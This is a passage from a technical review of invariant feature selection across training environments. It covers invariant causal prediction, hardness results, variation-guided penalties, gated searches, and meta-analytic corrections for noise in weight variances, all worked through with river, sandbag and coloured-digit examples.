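Rosenfeld and colleagues show how a nonlinear representation can fail. They construct one that uses only invariant features near the training data and all features everywhere else. The resulting predictor differs from the best invariant predictor on a tiny fraction of the training examples. With 1,000 spurious dimensions and one choice of settings, that fraction is at most about 3 in 100 trillion, so no realistic amount of training data would reveal the difference. In a sufficiently different environment, nearly all examples fall far from the training data, and the predictor behaves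 like one trained on pooled data. The theorem also applies to several alternatives to invariant risk minimization, including those based on loss variance.

This proves that such a representation exists but doesn't show that gradient descent would find it. Still, it means that steady weights on learned features are weaker evidence than steady weights on features fixed in advance. For a mask on a network's activations, it therefore matters whether the network stays frozen while the mask trains.

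### Keeping an effect for prediction

Suppose only the spread of rainfall differs between environments. The river's level equals rainfall plus noise of variance 1, and the number of sandbags equals the river's level plus noise of variance 1. Regressing the river's level on both rainfall and sandbags gives each a weight of 0.5, however much rainfall varies. The mean squared error is 0.5, half the error from using rainfall alone. In the original version of the example, the joint weights changed between environments because the noise in the river's level changed too.

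A predictor should keep sandbags as an input here. Gu and colleagues prove that when environments differ only through interventions on the features, the largest invariant set contains the direct causes of the target, any effects of the target that these interventions do not act on, and the other direct causes of those effects. The relationship between this set, which they call the "pragmatic direct causes", and the target also holds in a new environment if the interventions there affect only features that already shifted in training. Under these conditions, dropping sandbags would double the error without making the predictor more robust.

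Sandbags still don't cause the river's level, so the predictions would go wrong as soon as the council began delivering sandbags, a kind of change that the training environments didn't include. The distinction matters even before then to someone trying to lower the river, because removing sandbags wouldn't help.

A steady weight on a real cause can also differ from that cause's effect. In the reservoir example, if Var(U) is 1 in every training environment, the weight on the release stays at 1.5, which is the right weight for predicting the river from past releases. But if an operator decides to release one extra unit, the river rises by only 1, because that decision doesn't change how much snow melts.

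As interventions reach more of the target's effects, the largest invariant set shrinks towards the direct causes. According to Gu and colleagues, the set equals the direct causes when every direct effect with no other direct effect upstream has shifted and, apart from degenerate cases, only then. Checking this condition requires knowing which features are effects of the target, which is usually what comparing environments was meant to reveal.

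## Which regression should the weight come from?

A feature has one weight when it is the only input and another when the regression includes other features, and one of these weights can stay steady while the other varies. The identification condition doesn't determine which weight should guide a mask, since the weight that varies may belong to a cause. The worked numbers below come from the papers only where a source is named.

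### Alone or together

Take the river again, with rainfall X₁, level Y and sandbags X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise of variance 1

X₂ = Y + noise of variance τ²

Rainfall has a variance of 1 in both environments. Only τ² changes, from 1 to 4, as it might if the second town laid its sandbags less systematically.

In a joint regression, rainfall supplies one estimate of the level, with an error variance of 1, and the sandbags supply another, with an error variance of τ². Least squares counts each estimate in proportion to 1 divided by its error variance, then divides by the total so that the two weights add up to 1. The weights are therefore

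τ²/(1 + τ²) for rainfall and 1/(1 + τ²) for sandbags.

| | τ² = 1 | τ² = 4 | Variance of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall, joint regression | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.0225 |
| Sandbags, joint regression | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.0225 |
| Rainfall alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Sandbags alone | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.0278 |

The change affected only the sandbags, yet rainfall's joint weight moved as much as theirs. The two weights would have equal variances for any pair of τ² values, because their sum stays constant. The update rule of Javed and colleagues compares each variance with the average, so neither gate would ever move in this example.

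Dividing each variance by the squared mean weight does not reliably solve the problem. It identifies the right feature here, giving 0.053 for rainfall and 0.184 for sandbags, but only because rainfall has the larger weight. In the original river example, where rainfall's joint weight was 0.091 and then 0.048, the same division makes rainfall look about 180 times less stable than the sandbags.

Single-feature regressions get the chain right. They go wrong when a target has several causes and the correlation between those causes changes. Suppose the level depends on rain in a western and an eastern valley, each with a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is ρ:

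Y = X_W + X_E + noise.

A regression on the western rain alone gives it a weight of 1 + ρ, because the weight includes the effect of eastern rain that tends to fall at the same time. If rainfall in the two valleys is uncorrelated in the first environment and has a correlation of 0.5 in the second, the weight rises from 1 to 1.5. The weight on the eastern rain changes in the same way when it is the only input. A regression on both gives weights of (1, 1) in both environments. Unrecorded snowmelt caused the same problem in the reservoir example, but here the missing cause is in the data, so adding it to the regression fixes the problem.

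### Why coloured digits suit the joint fit

In the online coloured-digit test, Javed and colleagues fitted all twelve features together with logistic regression. The joint weights gave the right answer because they chose each digit's colour from its label alone. Once the label is known, the digit gives no further information about the colour, so the log-odds from the two cues add. A change in the link between colour and label therefore alters only the colour term. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the digit contributes log 3 (1.10) throughout, while colour contributes log 4 (1.39) or log 9 (2.20).

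In the chain, rainfall and sandbags are also unrelated once the level is known, and their evidence adds up, with rainfall counting 1 and sandbags 1/τ². But least squares converts that evidence into a number in the units of Y by dividing by the total, 1 + 1/τ², which makes rainfall's weight depend on the sandbags. Logistic regression predicts log-odds, so it doesn't divide by the total.

The digit's single-feature weight is also log 3. Both the joint and the single regression would therefore have worked, so the benchmark can't show which is the better choice.

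Javed and colleagues define a spurious feature in terms of that feature alone, but the weight they track comes from the joint fit. They expect this weight to settle at a fixed value for any feature with a constant average target. A small change to the cow example gives a counterexample. Suppose shape is right 75% of the time in both countries. In the first, the background is right in 80% of photographs, whether or not shape is. In the second, fog tends to spoil both cues at once, so the background is right in 90% of the photographs where shape is right and 80% of those where shape is wrong.

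The joint weight on shape is 1.10 in the first country and 0.81 in the second, although shape alone predicts the animal equally well in both. The background's weight rises from 1.39 to 1.79. The variances are 0.021 for shape and 0.041 for the background, so the mask would still rank the two correctly, but the background's variance is only about twice that of shape. With the coloured digits, the variance for the digit was exactly zero.

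### Sets have to pass together

The two river problems can occur in the same data. Let the level depend on rain in both valleys, and let the number of sandbags equal the level plus noise of variance τ². Rain in the two valleys has a correlation of 0 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second, and τ² again rises from 1 to 4. The table lists the weights for every non-empty set of features.

| Features in the regression | First environment | Second environment |
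|---|---|---|
| West | 1 | 1.50 |
| East | 1 | 1.50 |
| Sandbags | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| West, east | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| West, sandbags | 0.33, 0.67 | 1.04, 0.30 |
| East, sandbags | 0.33, 0.67 | 1.04, 0.30 |
| West, east, sandbags | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.20 |

When each feature is regressed alone, the sandbags have the steadiest weight of the three. When the regression includes all three features, every weight changes by 0.30 between environments. Only the regression on the two causes gives the same weights in both environments, and the variances of individual features from either of the other kinds of regression would not have revealed this. Whether a feature's weight is steady depends on which other features are in the regression, so a method has to test sets of features.

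Invariant causal prediction (Peters et al.) tests, for each subset of the features, including the empty one, whether a regression on that subset has the same weights and the same error distribution in every environment. It then reports only the features that belong to every subset that passes.

The test for linear models has two versions. The first leaves out one environment, fits the regression on all the others, and checks whether its errors in the left-out environment are larger than chance would explain. The second, faster version fits a single regression to all the data and compares the mean and variance of its errors between environments. It ignores the uncertainty in the fitted weights, so it is only approximate.

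Taking the intersection gives the method a simple guarantee. If each test rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, then with probability at least 1 − α every reported feature belongs to the true invariant set. This holds because a wrong feature can enter the intersection only if the test rejects the true set, which happens with probability at most α. The guarantee therefore needs no correction for the number of subsets tested. It also holds when the environments are too similar to identify anything, because the method then reports fewer features.

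The intersection of the invariant subsets is often empty. In the chain with one rainfall variable, only the sandbags changed, so the level has a variance of 2 in both environments. The empty set is therefore invariant, as is the set containing only rainfall, and their intersection is empty. Gu and colleagues give a larger example in their 2025 paper, with two causes, one effect and one irrelevant feature, in which only the link to the effect changes. Eight of the sixteen subsets are invariant. One contains only the two causes, but another is the empty set, so the intersection is again empty.

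Limited data can have the same result. If two rain gauges stand side by side, either one alone may pass the test, and the method then reports neither.

Peters and colleagues identify which interventions avoid this in linear models with Gaussian noise. Given enough data, the method finds all the causes if each feature has an environment with an intervention on that feature alone. Two environments are also enough if the noise of all the features changes at random between them. In some systems a single intervention is enough, if it acts on a cause that all the other causes influence directly. Interventions on effects only help to rule those effects out. In the chain, if the variance of rainfall also changed from 1 to 4, the empty set would fail and the method would report rainfall.

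Because the test also compares the errors, rainfall fails it in the original river example, and so does every other subset.

The computation also grows quickly with the number of features. The search can stop early if the empty set passes, or as soon as the subsets that have passed share no feature, but a useful answer requires testing every subset. Peters and colleagues suggest either assuming a maximum number of causes or first discarding most features with the lasso or a similar method. With thirty features and at most three causes, there are 4,526 subsets to test instead of about a billion. If the discarding step keeps all the causes with a probability of at least 1 − α, the final guarantee weakens to 1 − 2α.

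### How hard the search is

In a 2025 paper, Gu and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard even to decide whether any set of features has the same nonzero weights in two given environments. A cleverer algorithm is therefore unlikely to find the invariant set without trying so many subsets, at least for the general problem.

They show that a fast method for this question would also solve 3SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. A 3SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "v₁ or not v₂ or v₅", and the task is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause is true. A clause with three different variables has eight settings, and seven of them make it true. For each clause, the proof creates one feature for each of these seven settings. It then adds one extra feature for the whole puzzle, so a puzzle with k clauses becomes a regression problem with 7k + 1 features.

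In the first environment, the features are uncorrelated, and each has a weight of 1 in any set that contains it. In the second, the features are correlated so that the weights in a set all equal 1 only if the set includes the extra feature and exactly one setting for each clause, and no two settings contradict each other. Any invariant set therefore encodes a solution to the puzzle, and every solution gives an invariant set.

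The construction also shows that a feature's weight in a regression on that feature alone can be a poor guide to whether it belongs to an invariant set. With twenty clauses there are 141 features. Regressed on alone, each of the first 140 has a weight of 1 in the first environment and about 1.0007 in the second. The extra feature belongs to every invariant set, yet its weight changes twenty times as much, from 1 to 1.014.

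Gu and colleagues prove that the problem is still hard when there is at most one invariant set, so the difficulty doesn't come from having to choose among many. They separately prove that it is hard when each feature is correlated with only a few others, and when the non-invariant sets vary by a clear margin. Requiring the errors to have the same distribution in every environment, as invariant causal prediction does, doesn't remove the difficulty either.

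Unless P = NP, no fast method can always come even reasonably close to an invariant predictor when one exists. Sparsity, where the goal is a small set of useful features, is easier to approximate in practice. Finding the best small set is also NP-hard, but the lasso runs quickly and usually predicts nearly as well.

But this is a worst-case result. It shows that any fast method fails on some inputs, without showing how often such inputs occur. The inputs in the proof encode logic puzzles, and there is no particular reason to expect data about rivers or birds to resemble them. The result also concerns how computing time grows with the number of features, and with fifteen features a computer can try all 32,768 subsets. It doesn't apply to problems with helpful extra structure. Gu and colleagues show that if the causes are uncorrelated with one another in every environment and the identification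 condition holds, checking the single-feature weights is enough to find the causes. In that situation, a mask can safely rely on one variance per feature.

### A penalty guided by small sets

The second half of the same paper turns this observation into a method that lies between single-feature checks and a full search. It fits one linear predictor to all the data and penalizes each feature according to how much its best predictions vary across environments. With every feature scaled to a pooled variance of 1, it minimizes

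½ · mean_e E_e[(Y − β·X)²] + γ · Σ_j w_k(j) · |β_j|.

The penalty weight w_k(j) comes from small regressions that the method runs beforehand:

w_k(j)² = min over S of mean_e E_e[( (β^(e,S) − β^(S)) · X_S )²],

where S ranges over all sets that contain feature j and have at most k features. As before, β^(e,S) denotes the best weights on S in environment e, and β^(S) denotes the best weights on the pooled data. The expression inside the average is the squared difference between the two predictions. It doesn't change if someone measures rain in inches instead of millimetres.

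Because the method takes the minimum, a feature is not penalized if it belongs to at least one small set whose weights are the same everywhere. In the example with two valleys, k = 1 gives penalty weights of 0.25 for each valley's rain and 0.29 for sandbags, so a strong penalty would push all three coefficients to zero. With k = 2, the method also tries the two valleys' rain together, and the penalty weights for rain fall to zero while the one for sandbags stays at 0.29.

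The choice of k therefore determines how much computation the method uses. Gu and colleagues prove that the method recovers the invariant predictor for a large enough γ if the identification condition holds and every invariant feature belongs to some invariant set of at most k features. The second condition always holds when k is at least the number of invariant features, but then the search may be as slow as before. A smaller k is enough if, for example, the causes fall into groups of at most k and features from different groups are uncorrelated. The method still needs the identification condition. In the earlier example, where an effect had a weight of 0.4 in both environments, the method would penalize neither the cause nor the effect.

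The other setting, γ, controls how much predictive accuracy to give up for stability. In the chain with one rainfall variable, k = 1 is enough, and the sandbags' coefficient reaches zero at γ = 1.41. The table shows three values of γ. The last four columns give the mean squared error for different amounts of noise in the sandbags. Only τ² = 1 and τ² = 4 occur in training.

| γ | Weights on rainfall, sandbags | τ² = 1 | τ² = 4 | τ² = 9 | τ² = 25 |
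|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71, 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 1.24 | 2.55 |
| 0.71 | 0.86, 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 1.24 |
| 1.41 or more | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If new environments differ only moderately from the old ones, the intermediate predictor is the best of the three. A gate that can only be fully open or fully closed couldn't produce it. Gu and colleagues also show that, for any γ, the solution has the best worst-case performance when the covariance between each feature j and the target can shift by up to γ · w_k(j). The method therefore allows for larger changes in features that have already varied more.

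This penalty also avoids a weakness of the one Teney and colleagues placed on differences between classifiers. Training could remove their penalty by making the classifiers agree on the background. The method here calculates w_k(j) before it trains the predictor, so training can lower the penalty on an unstable feature only by using that feature less.

Gu and colleagues tested the method on the daily returns of 100 large American companies over 800 days. They predicted one property company's return from the other 99 returns on the same day and all 100 from the day before. With k = 2, this takes 19,900 small regressions in each environment. They trained on two 100-day periods, chose γ on the next 200 days, and tested on the four 100-day periods after that. The table shows R² in the worst of these four periods, averaged over 100 random training samples. A negative value means always predicting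 zero would have been better.

| Method | American Tower | Simon Property Group |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty guided by variation, k = 2 | 0.131 | 0.048 |
| Lasso | −0.199 | −0.018 |
| Best other method | 0.051 | −0.006 |

The lasso is the most informative comparison. The version of the method for many features adds a lasso penalty, so it becomes the lasso when γ is zero. The difference between the first two rows therefore comes mainly from the variation term. But the predictors explain only 13% and 5% of the variance in their worst periods.

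The gains were smaller on climate data. The task was to predict air temperature, two kinds of pressure and a measure of solar radiation in up to 60 regions of the world from the previous seven days. Gu and colleagues trained on 1950 and 2000, tuned on 2010 and tested on 2020. Their method had the lowest average error for all four quantities, but it beat the best alternative by only 2.5% to 3.4%, which is less than the typical variation between training samples. They also report that k = 1, 2 and 3 performed similarly, so single-feature weights seem to have been about as good a guide on these data as pairs or triples, regardless of the theoretical worst case.

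### Searching with gates

In their 2024 paper, Gu and colleagues keep the full problem and search for the set by gradient descent, using Gumbel gates whose temperature falls during training. A predictor g receives the gated features. Each environment also has an opponent f_e, a second model that receives the same gated features and looks for a pattern in the predictor's errors. The predictor and the gates minimize the following expression, while the opponents maximize it:

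Σ_e loss_e(g(m ⊙ X)) + γ · Σ_e E_e[ (Y − g(m ⊙ X)) · f_e(m ⊙ X) − ½ f_e(m ⊙ X)² ].

If the opponents are flexible enough, each does best by learning the gap between g and the best prediction for its own environment. The second sum then equals half the mean squared gap, summed over the environments. The penalty therefore measures variation in a joint regression, but that regression includes only the features whose gates are open, so it changes whenever a gate changes. In the chain, closing the sandbags' gate returns rainfall's weight to 1 in both environments and removes the penalty. If the loss is half the squared error, using rainfall alone minimizes the objective when γ exceeds 4.44.

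The opponents must not receive the closed features. An opponent that still received the sandbag feature would use it to predict the errors of a rainfall-only predictor, and would penalize that predictor for leaving it out. Gu and colleagues point out that the whole method would then reduce to ordinary least squares.

The first test used a linear version on simulated data with 70 features and two environments. The target had at least five causes and five direct effects. The equations for all the features and the amount of noise in the target changed at random between the environments. The squared error in the weights stayed at about 1.5 for pooled least squares, however much data it had, but fell to about 0.01 for the gated search with 1,000 examples per environment.

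Training was unstable, however, and the estimates improved more slowly with additional data than those of an ordinary regression would. Gu and colleagues fixed most of this by refitting with least squares on the features whose gates ended above 0.9. With 5,000 examples per environment, the result was very close to a regression that used the true causes from the start.

A smaller simulation with 15 features allowed a comparison with methods that try every subset. The error kept shrinking towards zero only for the gated search, a version of it that tries all subsets, and the closely related linear method of Fan and colleagues. It didn't for invariant causal prediction, invariant risk minimization or anchor regression, which also uses differences between environments.

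A more realistic test used a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a coloured light source, two rotating polarizers and several sensors. Its builders know which parts affect which, so the correct answer is known. The target was the infrared reading of a sensor behind the polarizers. Five of the eleven candidate features directly cause it: the red, green and blue brightness of the source and the angles of the two polarizers. One other sensor reading is an effect of the target. The first environment was the undisturbed device. In the second, the experimenters weakly disturbed the other sensors' readings. Each method received 1,000 examples from each environment.

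A nonlinear version of invariant causal prediction selected no features, probably because none of the causes had been disturbed. The target should therefore have had the same distribution in both environments, so the empty set would pass the invariance test. The gated search with neural networks recovered all five causes. Its linear version missed the polarizer angles, because the light that gets through depends on the squared cosine of the angle between them. A selection method based on random forests found only one cause, the red brightness, and added two irrelevant sensors.

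Gamella and colleagues, who published the light-tunnel data in 2024, also recorded the device while strongly disturbing one sensor at a time. Gu and colleagues used these recordings to measure how well each fitted network still predicted the target. A network that used only the true causes had an R² of about 0.91 in every case, and the network refitted after the gated search scored almost the same. A network trained on all the features did better except when the disturbance affected the feature that the target causes, where its R² fell by 0.2.

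The theory describes the best solution of the objective, but Gu and colleagues say in their 2025 paper that gradient descent isn't guaranteed to reach it. When the light-tunnel search had only 200 examples per environment, it sometimes chose the wrong features. In those runs, the original gated predictor did clearly better than least squares refitted on the chosen features. Refitting therefore makes sense only when there is enough data to trust the selection.

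## How can real instability be told from noise, units and rarity?

The identification condition compares exact weights. A regression on a finite sample only estimates them, so even an invariant feature gets a different weight in each environment. If k environments supply independent samples, the expected variance of the k estimates (dividing by k − 1) is

variance of the true weights + average sampling variance.

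Sampling variance is how much an estimate would vary between repeated samples from the same environment. A mask should respond only to the first term, but the raw variance also includes sampling variance. The worked numbers below follow from the formulas alone, except where a source is named.

In a least-squares fit, the sampling variance of a weight is

σ² / (n × r),

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the target, n is the number of examples, and r is the part of the feature's variance that the other features don't explain. With σ² = 1 and n = 100, a feature with r = 1 has a sampling variance of 0.01. If r is only 0.05, the sampling variance is 0.2. With two environments, a common feature would need a true weight that moves by about 0.6 to look that unstable.

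Rare and redundant features both have a small r. An on/off feature present in 5.3% of examples has a variance of 0.05, even if it is unrelated to all the others. For redundancy, suppose two adjacent rain gauges give readings with a variance of 1 each and a correlation of 0.975. Each weight then has a sampling variance of 0.2, but the errors nearly cancel when the weights are added, so their sum has a sampling variance of only 0.01. We can estimate the total effect of rain precisely from these data, but not how to divide it between the gauges. A variance mask could therefore close both gates and remove the rain signal entirely, even though its total effect is well estimated.

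Dividing the same data into more environments makes this worse. With 300 examples, the weight on the rare feature has a sampling variance of 0.2 across three environments and about 1 across fifteen. Teney and colleagues found that accuracy fell beyond fifteen environments, and suspected that each environment then had too little data and that the data was too uniform. According to *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025), additional environments leave fewer invariant sets, but the separate fits stay biased as long as each environment has few examples.

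### The noise floor of an online learner

A learner that takes a step of fixed size on every example never settles, because the noise in each new target moves the weight again. Take a single feature that is always +1 or −1, and a learning rate η, so that each step changes the weight by η times the prediction error times the feature. Each step shrinks the old deviation by a factor of 1 − η and adds noise of variance η²σ². These balance when

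V = (1 − η)²V + η²σ², which gives V = ησ²/(2 − η).

With σ² = 1 and η = 0.01, the weight keeps a variance of 0.005 even if nothing in the world changes. *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) derives the matrix version for the covariance Σ of many weights, Σ = (I − ηH)Σ(I − ηH)ᵀ + Q, where H is the curvature of the loss and Q is the covariance of the noise added by each step. Averaging each step over b examples divides both Q and the remaining variance by about b. *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* (2023) cites a general upper bound for linear regression, which is 0.0101 here, about twice the exact value.

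A smaller learning rate lowers the floor but also slows the weight's response to real changes. At η = 0.001, the floor is 0.0005, and the weight needs about 1,000 examples to cover 63% of a jump.

With plain gradient steps, this floor is the same for rare and common features, since a weight moves only when its feature is present. But Javed and colleagues trained with Adam, which divides each step by the recent typical size of that weight's gradient. A feature that is usually absent has a small typical gradient, so its weight moves further each time it appears. In their test, each digit is present in a tenth of the examples and each colour in half, so by this reasoning a digit's weight moves roughly √5 ≈ 2.2 times as far per appearance as a colour's, and its floor is higher by about the same factor. The noise therefore made it harder for the mask to single out the colours, and the mask succeeded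 because the colour weights really did move a lot.

The start of training is a bigger problem for rare features. All weights start at 0, and their climb to their proper values counts towards the running variance v. A feature present in one example in a thousand appears only 500 times during the 500,000 steps before the first gate update. If its weight climbs quickly to 1 and stays there, v is still about 0.03 by that update, roughly six times the value for a common feature that has reached its floor at η = 0.01. Requiring a minimum number of appearances before a gate may move would prevent this.

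Averaging the weight over time reduces the noise. According to *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), the average weight converges to the right value for quadratic losses even though the weights keep moving. For other losses, including the log loss in the coloured-digit test, the average can keep an error proportional to the step size. The method already stores a running mean u for each weight. In the example with η = 0.01, a mean with α = 0.999 has a variance of about 0.0005, a tenth of the weight's variance. Comparing values of u from times far apart would therefore reveal smaller real changes than v does.

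### Subtracting the expected noise

Medical statisticians have the same problem when they combine trials of one treatment. The estimated effects differ between trials by chance, and the true effects may differ too. Meta-analysis, the statistics of combining studies, has standard methods for separating these two sources of variation. The methods apply here if we treat each environment as a study and each weight as an estimated effect.

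Let ŵ_e be the estimated weight in environment e and s_e² its sampling variance. Cochran's Q adds up the squared deviations, each relative to its sampling variance:

Q = Σ_e (ŵ_e − w̄)² / s_e²,

where w̄ is the average of the estimates with weights 1/s_e². If all the true weights are equal, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, so its expected value is k − 1. A much larger Q is evidence of real variation.

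To estimate the size of that variation, B, the simplest method subtracts the average sampling variance from the observed variance and replaces a negative result with zero. Veroniki, Jackson and colleagues (2015), in *Methods to estimate the between‐study variance and its uncertainty in meta‐analysis*, list this as the Hedges–Olkin estimator, one of sixteen. The most common choice is the DerSimonian–Laird estimator. In *Power analysis for random‐effects meta‐analysis* it has the form

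B = max( 0, (Q − (k − 1)) / (S₁ − S₂/S₁) ),

where S₁ is the sum of 1/s_e² and S₂ the sum of 1/s_e⁴.

Here are two features in three environments of 100 examples each. The common feature has r = 1 and the rare one has r = 0.05.

| | Common feature | Rare feature |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated weights | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 |
| Sampling variance of each | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Observed variance | 0.04 | 0.16 |
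| Q (expected value 2 if stable) | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| Chance of a Q this large if stable | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Corrected variance B | 0.03 | 0 |

A mask that uses the observed variance would close the rare feature's gate first. After the correction, only the common feature shows real movement. Both estimators of B give the same results here because the environments are equally informative, but they can disagree if one environment is small. For estimates of 1.0, 1.0 and 1.8 with sampling variances of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.4, the Hedges–Olkin value is 0.07, while DerSimonian–Laird returns 0 because it gives the outlying estimate little influence.

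The correction is noisy too. As Veroniki and colleagues explain, replacing negative values with zero biases the estimate upwards. A perfectly stable feature with the rare feature's sampling variance would get an average B of 0.074 over repeated samples, and in 32% of samples its B would exceed the 0.03 of the common feature. For continuous data, they prefer restricted maximum likelihood or the Paule–Mandel estimator, which adjusts B until Q, recalculated with s_e² + B in place of s_e², equals k − 1. Neither would make a comparison of three environments reliable. Their recommended method gives 95% confidence intervals for B of 0.0008 to 1.57 for the common feature and 0 to 6.1 for the rare one, which are too wide for ranking features by B.

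Testing each feature separately avoids the ranking, but the Q test has little power. *Heterogeneity in Meta-Analyses of Genome-Wide Association Investigations* calls it "grossly underpowered" when there are very few studies, and reports that researchers usually apply it at the 10% level. *Evolution of Heterogeneity (I2) Estimates and Their 95% Confidence Intervals* considers low power common even in medical reviews, where the median number of trials is seven or twelve, depending on the type of review. Many experiments on invariance have only two or three environments. If the true weights are normally distributed with a variance of 0.2 across three environments, the test at the 10% level detects the variation 90% of the time for the common feature but only 32% for the rare one.

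So a small Q doesn't show that a feature is stable. An equivalence test takes as its null hypothesis that the weights differ, and rejects it only if the data show that they are close. *Sensitivity Analysis when Generalizing Causal Effects from Multiple Studies* (2025) tried one on treatment effects with little success. With the usual tolerances, the test had no power to detect real differences, probably because the estimates were not independent. With a tighter tolerance, its result depended heavily on the sample size. A mask that keeps every feature until the Q test rejects its stability will retain rare spurious features, while one that drops every feature until it passes an equivalence test will remove rare stable ones.

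Testing more features produces more false alarms. At the 5% level, the test would wrongly close the gates of about 25 out of 500 stable features. Dividing the level by 500 raises the threshold for Q from 6.0 to 18.4, so the common feature in the table, with a Q of 8, would then keep its gate open.

### Tests that compare errors

Many invariance tests compare prediction errors rather than weights. One in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) works like the faster version of invariant causal prediction, but compares only the average error between environments. It would miss the background's instability in the cow example. The pooled predictor gives a photograph on grass an 85% probability of showing a cow and one on sand 15%, while the true figures in the first country are 80% and 20%. The errors on grass and sand cancel in both countries, so the average error is zero in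 each. The variance of the errors would reveal the change, since it is 0.16 in the first country and 0.09 in the second.

The same paper also lists a test based on the generalized covariance measure, which checks whether errors in predicting the target correlate with errors in predicting the environment. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) found that this test almost always rejected invariance when strong interventions made the environment nearly predictable from the features. Another design, which grouped examples by their predicted value, wrongly rejected invariance 49.3% of the time. The best design had error rates between 6.0% and 8.7%. Both failures occur because interventions move the features into different ranges, and a test that doesn't fully adjust for the features can register that shift as a change in their relationship to the target.

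### Units and standardization

The variance of a weight depends on the scale of its feature, as the cow example showed. Recording rainfall in metres instead of millimetres multiplies the variance of its weight by a million. The published mask avoids this problem because all its features are 0 or 1, but measurements or network activations need to be put on a common scale before they are masked this way.

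Features are usually put on a common scale by dividing each one by its standard deviation. Doing this separately in each environment can make an invariant weight differ between environments. In the original river example, rainfall has a variance of 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second, and its weight is 1 in both. Dividing rainfall by each environment's standard deviation changes the weights to 3.16 and 4.47. Dividing by the pooled standard deviation, √15, gives 3.87 in both. Batch normalization, a network layer that standardizes activations within each training batch, causes the same problem if every batch comes from a single environment.

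Pooled standardization also removes the effect of rarity on the sampling variance. For the on/off feature with a variance of 0.05, the sampling variance falls from 0.2 to 0.01, the same as for a common feature. It doesn't help with the two rain gauges, because their variance is already 1 and the problem is that they are correlated.

But standardizing also shrinks real changes in a rare feature's weight. If the weight reverses from +1 to −1, it moves by only 0.45 in standardized units, less than a common feature whose weight moves from 1 to 0.5. This is reasonable if the feature stays rare, since few predictions depend on it. If it becomes common after training, the mask will have kept a feature whose link to the target reversed, because the change looked small.

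### Why relative variance can mislead

Dividing a weight's spread by its mean also cancels the units, but it can favour the effect over the cause in a joint regression, as it did in the original river example. In the chain of rainfall, river level and sandbags, suppose the variance τ² of the noise in the sandbags rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

| | τ² = 0.25 | τ² = 0.5 | Half the difference, divided by the mean |
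|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall, joint regression | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Sandbags, joint regression | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.09 |

Both weights move by 0.13, but the cause looks almost three times as unstable because its weight is smaller. This happens whenever τ² stays below 1, and the order reverses when τ² stays above 1. Correcting for sampling error doesn't change this, because both movements are real.

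Sampling noise makes dividing a weight's spread by its size less reliable. A stable feature with a true weight of 0.1 and a sampling variance of 0.01 has a relative spread of about 1 from chance alone, while the background in the cow example, whose true weight changes from 1.39 to 2.20, has a relative spread of only 0.23. For a feature with a true weight of zero, the ratio has no stable value. Teney and colleagues partly avoid this problem by dividing by the size of the whole weight matrix, which a single small weight hardly affects.

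### What the gate updates do with noise

The centred rule of Javed and colleagues subtracts (vᵢ − v̄)/‖v‖² from each gate parameter g. Suppose three features have variances of 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012, differences that could easily be noise. One update raises the first g by 2.7 and lowers the last by 2.7, which moves their gates from 0.5 to 0.94 and 0.06. The changes always sum to zero, so unless all the variances are exactly equal, every update moves some gate towards 0, even when every feature is stable.

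The mask's steps also grow as the weight variances shrink, because the denominator contains the squares of the variances. The outer parameters would move by 27 if all three variances were ten times smaller, and by 0.03 if they were a hundred times larger. Dividing by ‖v‖ instead of its square would make the step independent of the overall scale and reduce it to 0.05 here.

Javed and colleagues mention subtracting softmax(v) as an alternative. Softmax turns the variances into positive shares that add up to 1, and small variances produce nearly equal shares. If ten digit features have variance 0.01 and two colour features have variance 0.10, ten updates would hardly separate their gates, lowering the digit gates from 0.50 to 0.31 and the colour gates from 0.50 to 0.29.

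The uncentred rule in the paper's appendix only lowers gates, so the noise floor alone is enough to close one, and reducing p only delays this. For a stable feature with v = 0.005, two million steps at p = 0.001 lower g by 10 and reduce the gate to 0.00005.

Closing a gate also changes the variance that the rule measures, because the method tracks the raw weight before multiplication by the gate. If a feature's gate falls from 1 to 0.5 and the predictor compensates fully, the raw weight doubles and its variance quadruples. If the gate falls to 0.1, the variance becomes a hundred times its original value. A feature whose gate falls slightly by chance can therefore look more unstable at the next update, and its gate can fall further.

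Once a gate is almost shut, the effect can reverse. Hardly any gradient reaches the raw weight, the L1 penalty pulls it towards zero, and v shrinks. Suppose v has fallen to 0 for the two colour features but is still 0.01 for the ten digit features. The centred rule then raises g for colour by 8.3, enough to reopen a gate from 0.03 to 0.99 in one update. The published accuracies, measured at the end of training, show no sign of this, but the formula does not prevent it. Anyone who reuses the mask should check the code linked in the paper to see which rule runs and which weight it tracks.

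A second linear predictor that always receives every feature ungated would break both feedback loops, because its weights don't depend on the mask. Training two copies of this predictor on alternate examples would also help separate real variation from noise. The copies' weights follow the same real changes but have nearly independent noise, so their covariance over time estimates the real variation without a formula for the noise. The mask could then lower a feature's gate only when this covariance, in pooled standard units, exceeds a fixed margin, leaving every gate open if none does. The extra predictors take little compute when the features are fixed. However, the mask would still close the gate on a causal feature if its weight in the joint predictor changed because of another feature.

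## Where do environments come from when the data carry no labels?

Comparing weights between environments requires knowing which environment each example belongs to. Many data sets merge several sources without recording which examples came from where, so someone has to decide how to divide them. That division determines which features can look unstable. The worked numbers below come from the papers only where the text names a source.

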